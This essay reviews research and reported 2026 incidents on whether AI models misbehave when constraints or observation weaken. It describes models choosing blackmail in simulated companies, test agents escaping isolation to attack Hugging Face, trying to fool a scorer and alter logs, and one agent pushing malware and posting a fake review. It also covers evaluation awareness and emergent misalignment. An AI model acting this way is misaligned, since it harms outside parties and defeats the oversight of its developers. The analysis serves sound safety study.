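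The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. Short prompts made little difference, but long ones copied from the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made several models noticeably more generous. A long prompt copied from Claude did not. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave away far more when the researchers called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", a difference that is hard to attribute to a considered view about fairness.

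A model loses nothing by giving away $10, and Einwiller and colleagues suggest that an equal split may be a safe answer that the models learned in training. They also didn't vary who could see the decision. There seem to be few or no experiments that hide a model's choice from everyone, as Hoffman and colleagues used envelopes to hide students' choices. Such experiments would be hard to design because whoever runs a model can normally read what it writes.

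At least one paper, *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), tested models for wilful ignorance. It gave four models the job of launching systems in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. A model could first inspect evidence about a possible safety problem. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, a cancelled launch earned nothing, and inspecting the evidence lost up to 60.

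We can work out when looking raises a model's expected score. Suppose that a problem exists with probability $p$, that it always causes a failure, and that a model which finds it cancels the launch. Looking then avoids a loss of 150 points with probability $p$, so it saves $150p$ points on average. This is 15 points if $p$ is 10% and 105 points if $p$ is 70%. Since looking uses up 60 points, a model that only maximised its expected score would look in the second case but not in the first.

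The models didn't follow this calculation closely. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased inspections by at most 21 percentage points, although their explanations nearly always referred to expected costs and benefits. The severity of the possible problem mattered much more. OpenAI's o3 inspected the evidence 15% of the time when the problem was negligible and 89% when it was serious.

To test for wilful ignorance, Tafveez used 50 of the scenarios and varied the consequences of looking. When looking was free and created no duties, all four models always looked. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, 44% of people chose not to look, even though they only had to press a free button. This comparison favours the models, because those people could keep an extra dollar with a clear conscience if they didn't look, whereas the models gained nothing from ignorance.

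Tafveez then told the models that finding a problem would oblige them to fix it, which gave them a reason to look less often. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still looked every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked 96% of the time. o3's rate fell to 86%, and then to 40% when Tafveez added that the launch might be delayed or cancelled. Deducting 60 points for looking, with no duty to fix anything, reduced inspections much more for most of the models, to between 18% and 72%.

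Most of these models therefore seem to skip evidence because it is expensive, not because knowing would be inconvenient. o3 is a partial exception. In a further test on cases where it had declined to look, removing the duty to fix problems changed its decision 64% of the time. Tafveez chose these cases because they were likely to be sensitive to such changes, so the 64% doesn't show how often o3 avoids knowledge in general.

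### Telling a model that someone is watching

Researchers can also keep the rules and payoffs fixed and change only what they tell the model about observers. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. Each debate had four participants and ten rounds, and began with one of five notices. They measured message length and vocabulary variety (the number of different words divided by the total number of words). The table shows how much variety rose between the first and last rounds.

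| Content of the notice | Rise in variety | Average message length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (no observer named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience but aren't monitoring you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

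For vocabulary, only the difference between the highest and lowest rows was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that monitored models used more varied vocabulary than models told nobody was monitoring them. It also doesn't establish that human observers affect a model more than automated ones, although the paper draws that conclusion. Messages written for an audience were reliably longer than the others, but only by about 3%.

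Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that a second run gave almost identical results, but the match is suspiciously close. In three of the four conditions they repeated, the average rise agreed to within a tenth of a percentage point. Given the spread they report between debates, independent runs would typically differ by about two points. The two runs may have shared some data.

The study measured style and gave the debaters no opportunity to cheat, harm anyone or break a rule, so its results can't show whether models behave better when watched. The debaters defended similar positions in every condition, and an automated measure of emotional tone found no clear difference.

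*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports a test closer to conduct. The researchers put hints in questions and checked whether models mentioned them when explaining their answers. Models mentioned the hints 20.7% of the time normally and 21.8% of the time when told that someone was monitoring their reasoning. With about 1,900 trials in each group, the true increase is unlikely to be more than about four points.

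When the researchers asked directly, the models nearly always confirmed that they had seen the hint. The paper concludes that the models had deliberately left it out, but their confirmation doesn't show this, because a model can find a hint in the conversation when asked, whether or not the hint affected its earlier answer.

### Why "nobody is watching" is information

A model can learn that it is unobserved only from its input, whereas a person alone in a room doesn't usually need to be told. Researchers are therefore tempted to tell the model that nobody is monitoring the conversation, but this may suggest a test, because ordinary users have little reason to say so.

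A sentence meant to convince a model that nobody is watching can be evidence that the model is being tested. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations are tests, and that such a sentence appears in one test in ten but only one ordinary conversation in a thousand. It will then appear in 100 tests and 99 ordinary conversations. After reading it, a well-informed model should raise its estimate of the chance that it is being tested from 1% to about 50%.

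Telling a model that nobody will find out can also suggest that the user wants it to do something improper, since people who say this often do. If the model then misbehaves, it may be following the hint, and if it refuses, it may have recognised a trap. Neither result shows what the model would do if nobody had mentioned observation.

Researchers could instead vary ordinary features of a task, such as whether payments are routinely reviewed before they go through. They would still need to check whether the change affected how often the model suspected a test.

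### Recognising a test

A model may recognise that researchers are probably testing it, even if it hasn't been told. This is called evaluation awareness. A recognised test resembles accountability because the people running it can read the result and retrain the model.

The best-known evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), which placed models in simulated companies, gave them access to sensitive information and threatened their goals or continued operation. Some models chose harmful actions, including blackmail. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and about 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test.

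We would expect this if models behaved better when they thought someone was assessing them. But Lynch and colleagues didn't assign these beliefs at random, so a line of reasoning that led towards blackmail might also have made the model more likely to call the situation real. What a model writes about its situation may also not match whatever influences its decision, as the missing hints in the monitoring experiment suggest.

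Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published later in 2025, describes a more direct method. Researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, and harmful behaviour increased in some of the tests. This is better evidence of causation because the researchers changed the internal activity themselves, but the intervention could also have disturbed other things, including the model's general caution.

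Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, because the model may behave worse when it doesn't recognise a test. It can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret, since a model that treats a scenario as fiction may play a villain because the story seems to call for one. Okamoto and colleagues used an informal Slack conversation partly to avoid this problem, and a routine order for toner is less suspicious than a blackmail plot. But a supplier list in which every legal option is slower, more expensive and worse might still look like a test to a model trained on descriptions of many tests.

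## What AI agents have done outside controlled experiments

In July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations during hacking tests that OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) were running separately. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Both testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the agents may seem comparable to looters during a police strike.

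But a safeguard can block an action, or it can deter an agent that knows about it. Both testers had turned off classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests or replies and block them. Since classifiers mainly block, turning them off lets an agent do things it would have tried anyway. The agents' conduct would resemble human disinhibition only if they noticed that breaking the rules now had weaker consequences and held back less as a result. Testing this means giving the same agents the same tasks under tighter constraints.

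### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a collection of 898 exercises. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret code called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what went wrong. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some gained control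 of parts of its systems. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had turned off its classifiers and was using a simpler system prompt than in its products. It had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they broke out. Human oversight was also weak. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an earlier group of agents that was using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such missed signals. The July agents probably didn't know about any of this, because OpenAI says it had erased the earlier messages before they started.

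The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI emphasises that they were trying to find the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues found that most of them mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise, but their instructions said that they would fail if they used anything except the intended flaw, and they expected a scoring program to check their records. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, 97 mentioned wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. For about 60%, the main motive was to understand the scorer. An AI system did this classification, and the investigators had no time to check it closely.

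OpenAI wasn't checking how agents got their flags, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated ones. They had overestimated how much scrutiny they would face. Unlike Gyges, who misbehaved because nobody could see him, these agents expected an examiner to see nearly everything and spent much of their effort on deceiving it, much as an official might falsify the accounts because an audit is certain.

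The threat of failing also meant little to an agent with an impossible exercise. Suppose an agent cares only about passing, and that cheating rules out passing honestly. If $h$ is its chance of passing honestly and $u$ is its chance of fooling the scorer, it should cheat when

$$u > h$$

An agent with a 60% chance of solving the exercise would do worse by trying to fool the scorer if that had only a 10% chance of working. When the exercise is impossible, the agent's chance of solving it, $h$, is zero, so any chance of fooling the scorer is an improvement.

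The agents' behaviour fits this calculation. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of all the exercises but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. OpenAI had removed the same safeguards for both kinds of exercise, so weak safeguards alone can't explain why the trouble was concentrated in the unsolved ones.

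### Knowing it was forbidden

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside what they were allowed to do. One noted this and carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". This conflicts with an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents might not have considered their actions cheating and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Fortune account drew on Hugging Face's own technical review, while Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents had written before acting, so Wijk and colleagues provide better evidence of what the agents knew.

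Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One refused to take part, and another avoided disrupting Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found at most six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did so.

The accounts also differ on whether the agents succeeded in falsifying their records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent altered the recorded result of a command, always as a small trial. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators found much sign that agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. But the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read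 the transcripts, and they warn that its descriptions of the agents may be too charitable.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned exercise. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran under tighter constraints, using the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products.

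That is a very large effect, but OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, and the prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. An employee who stops doing something after a clear reminder that it isn't allowed may not be afraid of punishment. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the agents' set-up mattered, but much weaker evidence that they misbehaved because they expected no consequences.

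### The AI Security Institute's runs

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks. It had turned off the developers' classifiers and deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
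|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One model took nearly all the actions, although the others also had internet access, so differences between the models probably mattered too. But the behaviour arose independently less often than the table suggests. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left behind.

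That agent was trying to solve its exercise by getting malicious code into a public software project. A diagram reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes AISI's technical paper, suggests that the agent picked the project by mistake, thinking it was connected to the exercise. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then used a second invented identity to post a favourable review that looked independent. The attempt failed because a human maintainer refused the code.

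It is much less clear than in the OpenAI case whether this agent knew it was doing something forbidden. AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet. AISI also can't say how far the agent understood that its targets were real. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that models in this case and in a separate incident at Anthropic seemed to reason about whether they were in a simulation. The agent's denials may mean that it knew it was doing wrong, or that it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise and deceived him as a step in completing it.

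AISI reports no matching runs with classifiers on or with restricted internet access, so the case can't show that weaker constraints changed what the agents were willing to do. Open internet access did make it possible for them to reach real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding the intended limits. But agents also exceeded those limits in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so an apparently impossible task wasn't the only cause.

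AISI later searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such a search could show how rare the behaviour is, but it wouldn't isolate the cause unless the transcripts included tests that were similar except for their constraints.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents at OpenAI, AISI, Anthropic and Meta involved different failures but shared a lack of monitoring. This helps explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner. It could explain the misbehaviour itself only if the agents knew how little monitoring there was, and neither OpenAI nor AISI reports that they knew.

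### Persistence, reward, imitation or impunity

OpenAI and AISI attribute much of this behaviour to persistence. An agent that keeps looking for ways to finish its task will eventually try some that its developers never intended. A reader replying to a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators suggested that even communicating with other agents and hiding information may simply be useful ways to complete a task. The large share of unsolved exercises on the message board supports this explanation. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, although they had more time to come across it.

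Persistence is a weaker explanation for why some agents gave up their own chances to help others. Several carried out trials that could end their own runs so that the rest could learn about the scorer. One had a very large budget left and hesitated, but the other agents persuaded it to go ahead. Many of these volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. Still, an agent that wanted only to complete its own task would have had no reason to make that sacrifice.

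Habits learned from reward could explain both the cheating and the cooperation. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and found that some had also learned to use improvised channels. OpenAI had also accidentally rewarded rule-breaking. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website didn't allow this. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

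However, the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, because the independent investigators had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose. Growing skill could also explain part of the increase, since a more capable model can break into more systems. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so OpenAI's training doesn't explain what that model did, though similar accidents may have happened at Anthropic.

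Some agents may also have copied each other. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent finding a way in. But the discovery made the attack more promising, so many might have joined even if they hadn't seen others join. Twenty-one of the 100 in the sample mentioned helping other agents, and 25 had received an assignment from another agent.

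The agents also restrained each other at times. When one wanted to email a real researcher from a hacked account, it asked the others for permission and dropped the plan when another agent objected. This looks more like following a group's norms, as anonymous people often do, than a general loss of restraint. But these agents weren't anonymous to each other. They used names, and some signed their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. Imitation can't explain how the trouble at AISI began, because the first agent to go out of bounds had no earlier example to follow.

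OpenAI's agents may have responded to impunity as humans do, since they knew the rules, had fewer safeguards than usual and broke the rules anyway. But they expected a strict check, were pursuing an assigned task and wrote very little about whether humans would catch them. The last point is ambiguous, because a disinhibited person may also stop thinking about who might object, and a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its decisions.

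A better test would keep the instructions the same and vary only what happens when an agent breaks a rule. In some runs, the software would pause the agent's work after each violation, and in others nothing would happen. Agents would then learn from experience how weak the enforcement was, without being told that nobody was watching. If unpunished agents broke more and more rules, even on exercises they could solve honestly, their behaviour would look much more like a response to impunity.

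OpenAI's research model may have learned to break rules during training, since some of its rule-breaking earned rewards. That training overlapped with the weeks in May when agents were using the first message board. People who repeatedly get away with cheating may also learn to cheat more. If the model learned this way, its behaviour could resemble a human response to impunity without having come from human writing.

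## Whether models inherit human responses to weaker constraints

An AI agent that behaves worse under weaker constraints may have inherited this tendency from human writing, but there are other possible explanations.

### Four routes to the same behaviour

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices, and a manager approves each payment. The manager goes on leave, and payments now go through automatically. The agent then starts splitting large invoices to avoid a spending limit.

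The agent may be imitating how people behave. Its training text describes many clerks, some of whom cut corners when the boss was away, and it may have learned to do the same. Or it may be acting like a character in a story. In many stories, unchecked power corrupts someone or an AI escapes its controls, and the agent's situation may resemble the start of one. In that case, it is copying what people write about power and machines, which may differ from how people usually behave.

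Another possibility is that developers rewarded good conduct only in the kinds of task they graded, and none of those involved paying invoices. The agent might then have split invoices even while the manager was still there. Finally, the agent may have a goal, such as paying suppliers on time, and have worked out that nobody will now stop it from getting around the spending limit to achieve it.

These routes lead to different predictions:

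| Route | Distinguishing prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | The agent responds to things that affect people but don't help its task, such as a colleague's excuse | Compare its behaviour with human experiments that nobody has published yet |
| Playing a part | It behaves worse when the setting resembles a familiar story, even if the rules and incentives are the same | Vary the drama, the agent's name or the way its training text portrays AI |
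| Patchy training | It misbehaves in ungraded kinds of task, whether or not anyone is watching | Add graded examples of one kind of task and see whether conduct improves there |
| Calculating | It breaks a rule only when that helps its goal and is likely to work | Vary separately how much rule-breaking helps and how likely the agent is to be stopped |

Several routes can operate at once. For example, people weigh up risks, so a model that imitated them well would sometimes do so too.

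### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), gives the fullest account of how human tendencies could get into an AI assistant. It proposes that a model learns to write many characters during pretraining, the initial training on text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

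Some of their evidence is anecdotal. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". In another test, the researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded it. The test shows that a model can draw on such writing to play a part. But because the researchers' opening implied that there was a secret goal, the test is poor evidence that the model had one beforehand.

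Comparing a model before and after post-training is more informative. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant the model would calculate the odds of a dice roll, and tails meant it would plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model, which had only been pretrained, typically gave each outcome about a 50% chance. So this preference came from post-training, and it affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

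Researchers have rarely made the same comparison on the human experiments about power. Vijjini and colleagues tested no base model, but one of their results is some evidence of imitation. In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than other members, and four of the six models reproduced this pattern. When GPT-4.1 played the senior character, "I", "me" and "my" made up 1.66% of its words, compared with 2.32% when it played the junior one. Stories about power seldom mention pronouns, so the models probably learned this from how people write. The pattern is only a matter of style, though, so it doesn't show that models also copy how bosses treat people.

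Imitation could also make a model behave differently when it gains power, even where power does not change how people behave. In the earlier example, half of all officials accept bribes, but only because people willing to do so are more likely to seek office. A model that has learned to predict officials will predict bribery half the time, and if it is then given an official's role, it may accept bribes at a similar rate.

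### When narrow training spreads

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when they trained models to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then said in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) puts the rate of such behaviour on unrelated tasks at about 20%.

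Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that a malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to secretly sabotage a user's code, so training a model to do so makes the Assistant more malicious in general. In support of this explanation, a model trained on examples where the user asks for insecure code learns to write the same code but doesn't become broadly malicious, because a helpful assistant would also have complied.

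Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that was strongly associated with emergent misalignment. The pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Misbehaviour increased when the researchers strengthened the pattern and decreased when they suppressed it.

Emergent misalignment suggests how impunity could do lasting harm. An agent rewarded for undetected rule-breaking may learn to be the kind of character that breaks rules, unless the rule-breaking seemed permitted. But emergent misalignment is a response to training, so it doesn't show that a model behaves worse as soon as constraints weaken.

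Good conduct can also generalise. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports less encouraging results from training models on written rules of character. None of the models gave egregiously misaligned answers in the standard test, but subtler misalignment appeared in 15% to 40.5% of answers, depending on how the rules were presented, compared with 1% for an ordinary open model. Some of the flagged answers were merely politically sensitive, so these rates probably overstate the problem.

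### Changing what models read about AI

If models misbehave because their training text describes AI misbehaving, changing that text should change how they behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on text that differed only in what it said about AI. The models then answered 4,174 questions in which an AI had to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving its developers. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training.

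| Training text | Questions matched by the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents added about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Documents added about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI improved the answers, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. The bad examples had a much weaker effect. For each matched question, the model read an average of almost 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose badly. It still chose badly only 51% of the time, about the same as choosing at random, and the documents had no effect on the other questions. After post-training, this model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it.

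The good examples had a large effect that persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the added documents came close to teaching the model how to pass this test, and the models were too small to act as agents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test on a larger model with some of the same documents. OpenAI trained one copy on the good examples, another on the bad ones and a third on neither, then gave all three the same training in reasoning. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked as expected, but with smaller gaps. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored similarly, and at least as high as the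 third copy. Average scores on the agent tests didn't differ significantly. Training on stories about AI misconduct may have made such issues more prominent to the model, however the stories ended.

Anthropic had more success with a specific problem, the use of blackmail by some of its models in simulated companies. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail mainly to gaps in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in avoiding harm had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to these chats, harmful behaviour in the agent tests fell substantially, even though the tools were no use for the tasks.

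They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining where later training had left a gap, and treated the test as the start of a dramatic story. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's intended character cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

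Anthropic was less careful in public. The Next Web (2026) quotes its researchers as saying that the source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't establish this, because stories about AI behaving well might reduce blackmail even if stories about evil AI hadn't caused it. A direct test would be to remove stories about rebellious AI from the training data of a model capable of blackmail.

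None of these experiments changed how the training text portrayed people. To find out whether models inherit a human response to power, researchers would have to change how the text portrays tyrants and embezzlers, as Tice and colleagues did for its portrayal of AI. This would be much harder, because human misconduct appears throughout history, fiction and the news, and a model trained without these accounts might also be worse at recognising misconduct.

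### The case against inheritance

Some theories of how power affects people can't apply to models directly. A model has no testosterone, which predicted how strongly leaders responded to power in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment. It didn't evolve from ancestors who left more descendants by exploiting power. It doesn't go hungry or keep what it takes, and it needn't fear losing its job. A model that learns from text to describe greed perfectly may still have nothing to gain by being greedy.

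In people, power may also affect behaviour largely through emotion. If so, a model would need something that works like emotion to respond to power in the same way. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity for each emotion. The same patterns appeared in situations that only implied an emotion, such as when a user mentioned an eviction notice.

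The researchers then strengthened some of these patterns while the model compared pairs of activities. Strengthening "blissful" on an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, best known for ranking chess players, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual version of that scale, the model would then choose the activity over a previously equal one about 77% of the time with "blissful" strengthened and 15% with "hostile" strengthened. The patterns also affected how often the model cheated on tasks or chose blackmail. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* describes one such test, in which the model began to cheat when the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation.

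So at least one model has internal patterns that influence its behaviour somewhat as emotions influence ours. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) rightly cautions that this is evidence about emotion concepts, not about complete artificial emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state in its activity. The patterns follow whatever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, whereas a manager's confidence may carry over from one meeting to the next. The model can still look back at earlier text, which might have a similar effect.

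Evidence for the link with power is also missing. The approach-inhibition theory predicts that gaining power produces positive emotion, which then makes people bolder. Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments cover only the second step, from emotion to behaviour. Nobody seems to have tested whether giving a model control over others, or removing its supervisor, strengthens any of these patterns. The cheating doesn't fit the theory well either, and looks more like what a cornered character does in a story. Desperation usually comes with threats and a lack of power, which under the theory should make people more inhibited.

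Text is also a poor record of what people do when nobody is watching. An embezzler who is never caught has little reason to write about it, and an official who turns down a bribe may leave no record. Scandals make the news, and novelists need their characters to change. Models may therefore learn what people believe about power, including psychological findings that later failed to replicate. For example, a model could gamble more after reading that its character had stood in an expansive pose, though such poses don't seem to make people gamble more. The agreeable characters in Zakazov and colleagues' study fit this pattern because they behaved as most readers would expect, not as agreeable people did. Leaked emails and anonymous forum posts show models some less guarded behaviour, but these are also a biased sample.

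Finally, later training can overwrite what a model has learned from text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which models choose ships for trading runs. They trained one model on 190 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of documents, half of them about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples of the job in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first, the figure fell to 13%.

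If so few examples can reverse a motive that researchers instilled on purpose, a human tendency learned from ordinary text might not survive post-training either. The comparison isn't exact, because pretraining uses far more text and human tendencies appear throughout it. A second model, trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers, was also harder to change. With 164 examples that favoured the charter, its rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46%. Some motives may be more durable than others, though this evidence comes from one artificial job.

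### What would follow either way

Even if models inherit none of the human response to power, they may behave worse when they are unlikely to face consequences. Computer programs have learned to play Go better than any human by practising only against themselves, which shows that training can produce play aimed at winning without any human examples. Marks and colleagues accept that heavy reinforcement learning could likewise give a language model goals that don't belong to any human-like character.

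They also describe a subtler possibility. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to adopt whichever character keeps a particular user talking, even though none of those characters wants to prolong the conversation. Similarly, a model rewarded for finishing tasks might learn to switch to a less scrupulous character whenever a scrupulous one gets stuck. Every character would seem human, but the choice between them would depend only on what had worked before. An experiment that looked for greed or a feeling of power could miss this.

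Inheriting human responses does not have to make models behave worse, because people often show restraint even when they are unlikely to be caught, as they did in the die-roll experiments and during the Finnish police strike. A model that accurately copied the behaviour of the whole population would copy this restraint too, and might behave better than one that only maximised its chance of completing a task.

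However, a model that copies a population's behaviour is risky even if few people in that population misbehave. If one person in 1,000 would loot a shop during a police strike, the other 999 can be trusted every night. But if a model acts like the looter in one run out of 1,000, any run could be the one that misbehaves, and a company that runs it a million times should expect about 1,000 cases of similar misconduct. Dramatic situations could make such cases more common, because models learn from written accounts and writers choose to describe the looters.

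### Why good conduct under supervision tells us little

An honest official and a frightened one will both file accurate expenses while an auditor is checking them. Suppose we think an official is equally likely to be either. With an auditor present, the honest official files correctly 99% of the time and the frightened one 95% of the time. After 20 correct claims in a row, the odds that the official is honest are

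$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^{20} \approx 2.3$$

to one, or about 70%. Now suppose that with no auditor, the frightened official files correctly only half the time. Two correct claims would then give odds of about 3.9 to one, or 80%. Two unaudited claims therefore tell us more than 20 audited ones, provided that the official doesn't suspect a secret check.

Baines and colleagues built the same ambiguity into their ship-choosing job, where most of the training examples rewarded both motives equally. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that two models with identical training in good conduct could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. A developer who looked only at the models' behaviour during the good-conduct training could have missed the difference.

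Asking a model about its values may not help either. The dispatcher that had switched to profit endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the one that still followed it. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable ship. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a similar gap after training ordinary models on what an emergently misaligned model had written about itself. These models became misaligned too, mainly in what they did as agents and less in what they said.

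Training a model to pass a test can make that test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail after Anthropic trained it on similar dilemmas. But in situations unlike those in its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. People can also make a test less informative by preparing for it, as when restaurant staff clean the kitchen before an inspection they know about.

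Supervised tests can reveal more when good conduct requires giving something up. Baines and colleagues compared two models that had sounded much the same in conversation, raising the price of the ship that the charter required. The model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing that ship, while the model that had seen 164 profit-seeking examples chose it less often as the price rose.
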